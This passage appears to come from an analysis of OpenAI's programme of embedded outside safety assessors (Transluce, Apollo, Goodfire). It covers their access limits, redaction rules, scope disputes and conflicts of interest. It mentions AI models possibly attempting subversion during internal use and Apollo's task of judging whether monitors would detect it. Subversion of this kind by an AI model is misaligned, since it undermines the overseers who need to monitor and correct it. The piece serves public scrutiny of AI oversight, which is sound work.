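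Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover a lot, since almost everything Transluce learns inside OpenAI will be non-public at first. Transluce does not list a rule like Apollo's against redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. It can, however, state publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

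The larger restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, however serious, so its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. Apollo argued in September that some of the most severe risks arise before a model is released. Transluce's public report will not directly help with unreleased models, although what it writes about the tests may also apply to later models.

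The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on anything the published report leaves out.

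### How far the access falls short

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Outside critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging software.

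Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. An assessor can request a document only if she knows or suspects it exists. An employee who knows about a problem may not want to raise it with OpenAI listening.

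In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both descriptions could be true, since a researcher can have deep access to a model without access to the discussions about it.

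Mowshowitz says some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Recent dismissals at OpenAI had already made contact between its staff and outsiders a sensitive subject. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

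The three denied mishandling information and wrote in an open letter on 8 October that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees who remember the case may hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo, even if they are on the approved list.

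In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

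Chen's reported reply leaves open whether the first stage is that narrow. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and widen the scope later. However, it had announced that Apollo's first stage would include access to selected "models and training checkpoints" (saved copies of a model at different points in training), both in the plural. EconoTimes reports that even before this disagreement, Apollo had said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

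Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access wasn't enough to assess the claims OpenAI had given Apollo. One claim, "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", covers every internal use of every model, so a team that examines one part of one model's training can't confirm it.

A rough calculation shows how much the scope matters when an assessor finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's models have attempted subversion, that a narrow assessment would detect it 30% of the time, and that the assessor never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the remaining chance of subversion is

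(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If broader access raised the detection rate to 80%, a clean report would reduce the chance to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

These figures are all invented, but a clean report from a narrow assessment should change people's minds much less than one from a broad assessment. The risk is that the public will hear only that independent experts spent four months inside OpenAI and found no subversion.

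### Why the groups might accept limited access

The same reasoning is also an argument for taking part. Even a narrow assessment can find a counterexample, and a 30% chance of detecting a serious problem is far better than none. Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups and given them valuable questions, but should also make clear that it had not kept Altman's promise.

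Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment based on broader access. The pilot will let Transluce find out which records exist and which it needs, and let OpenAI see whether outsiders can handle confidential material safely. Outside evaluators have generally not had access to this kind of information before.

A group that refused the terms would protect its reputation from a weak assessment, but it would learn nothing about OpenAI's training. If it accepts them and keeps the right to describe the limits of its work publicly, it can at least report what it could not check. Meinke's complaint came less than three weeks after the announcement, so people already know to ask how much of OpenAI's training Apollo saw.

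The main drawback is that a weak assessment can make stronger oversight less likely. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by inviting in groups like Apollo. If lawmakers accept this argument, the groups' participation will have helped OpenAI avoid a regulator that could demand access. The public disagreement with Apollo makes the argument harder to defend.

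### Conflicts of interest

Goodfire has the most complicated position, because Anthropic owns shares in it and OpenAI has considered buying it. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. That suggests some independence, but the hope of a large contract or a better offer could still give Goodfire a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

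Anthropic's stake in Goodfire also raises the worry that knowledge of OpenAI's training could benefit a rival. A small shareholder normally has no right to see a client's confidential information, and OpenAI knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire, so it presumably considers the risk manageable. Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers, who can check its advice themselves. These conflicts would matter more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence that a model was safe.

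Apollo sells a monitoring product, Watcher, and at OpenAI it will judge whether monitoring systems would detect subversion. It could gain customers if a leading lab's monitors turned out to be weak, but a harsh report might lose it OpenAI's business and cooperation. Another difficulty is that Apollo may have to assess safeguards it helped to test in earlier projects with OpenAI. The board seats it reserves for independent directors offer some protection, and Meinke's public criticism suggests that Apollo is willing to annoy OpenAI when it thinks its work is at stake.

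Transluce is taking no fee, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Under its independence policy, donors have no editorial control, but a large share of its 2025 revenue came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those donors might dislike a harsh report, or they might have donated because they wanted one. Transluce will document its working conditions in its report, following AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

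OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and competing interests. Its rules for the whole programme cover disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the organisation it assesses. These checks are sensible when outsiders handle trade secrets, but they also give OpenAI some influence over who examines it.

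Assessors would depend on OpenAI for access even if they were all charities that took no money. OpenAI decides how much they see and whether they come back. Companies generally pay their own financial auditors too, but the law requires them to give auditors access to their accounts, so they can't simply shut out one who asks difficult questions. OpenAI has not finalised the details of Transluce's larger assessment in 2027, so it may be able to read the first report before deciding how much access to give for the second.
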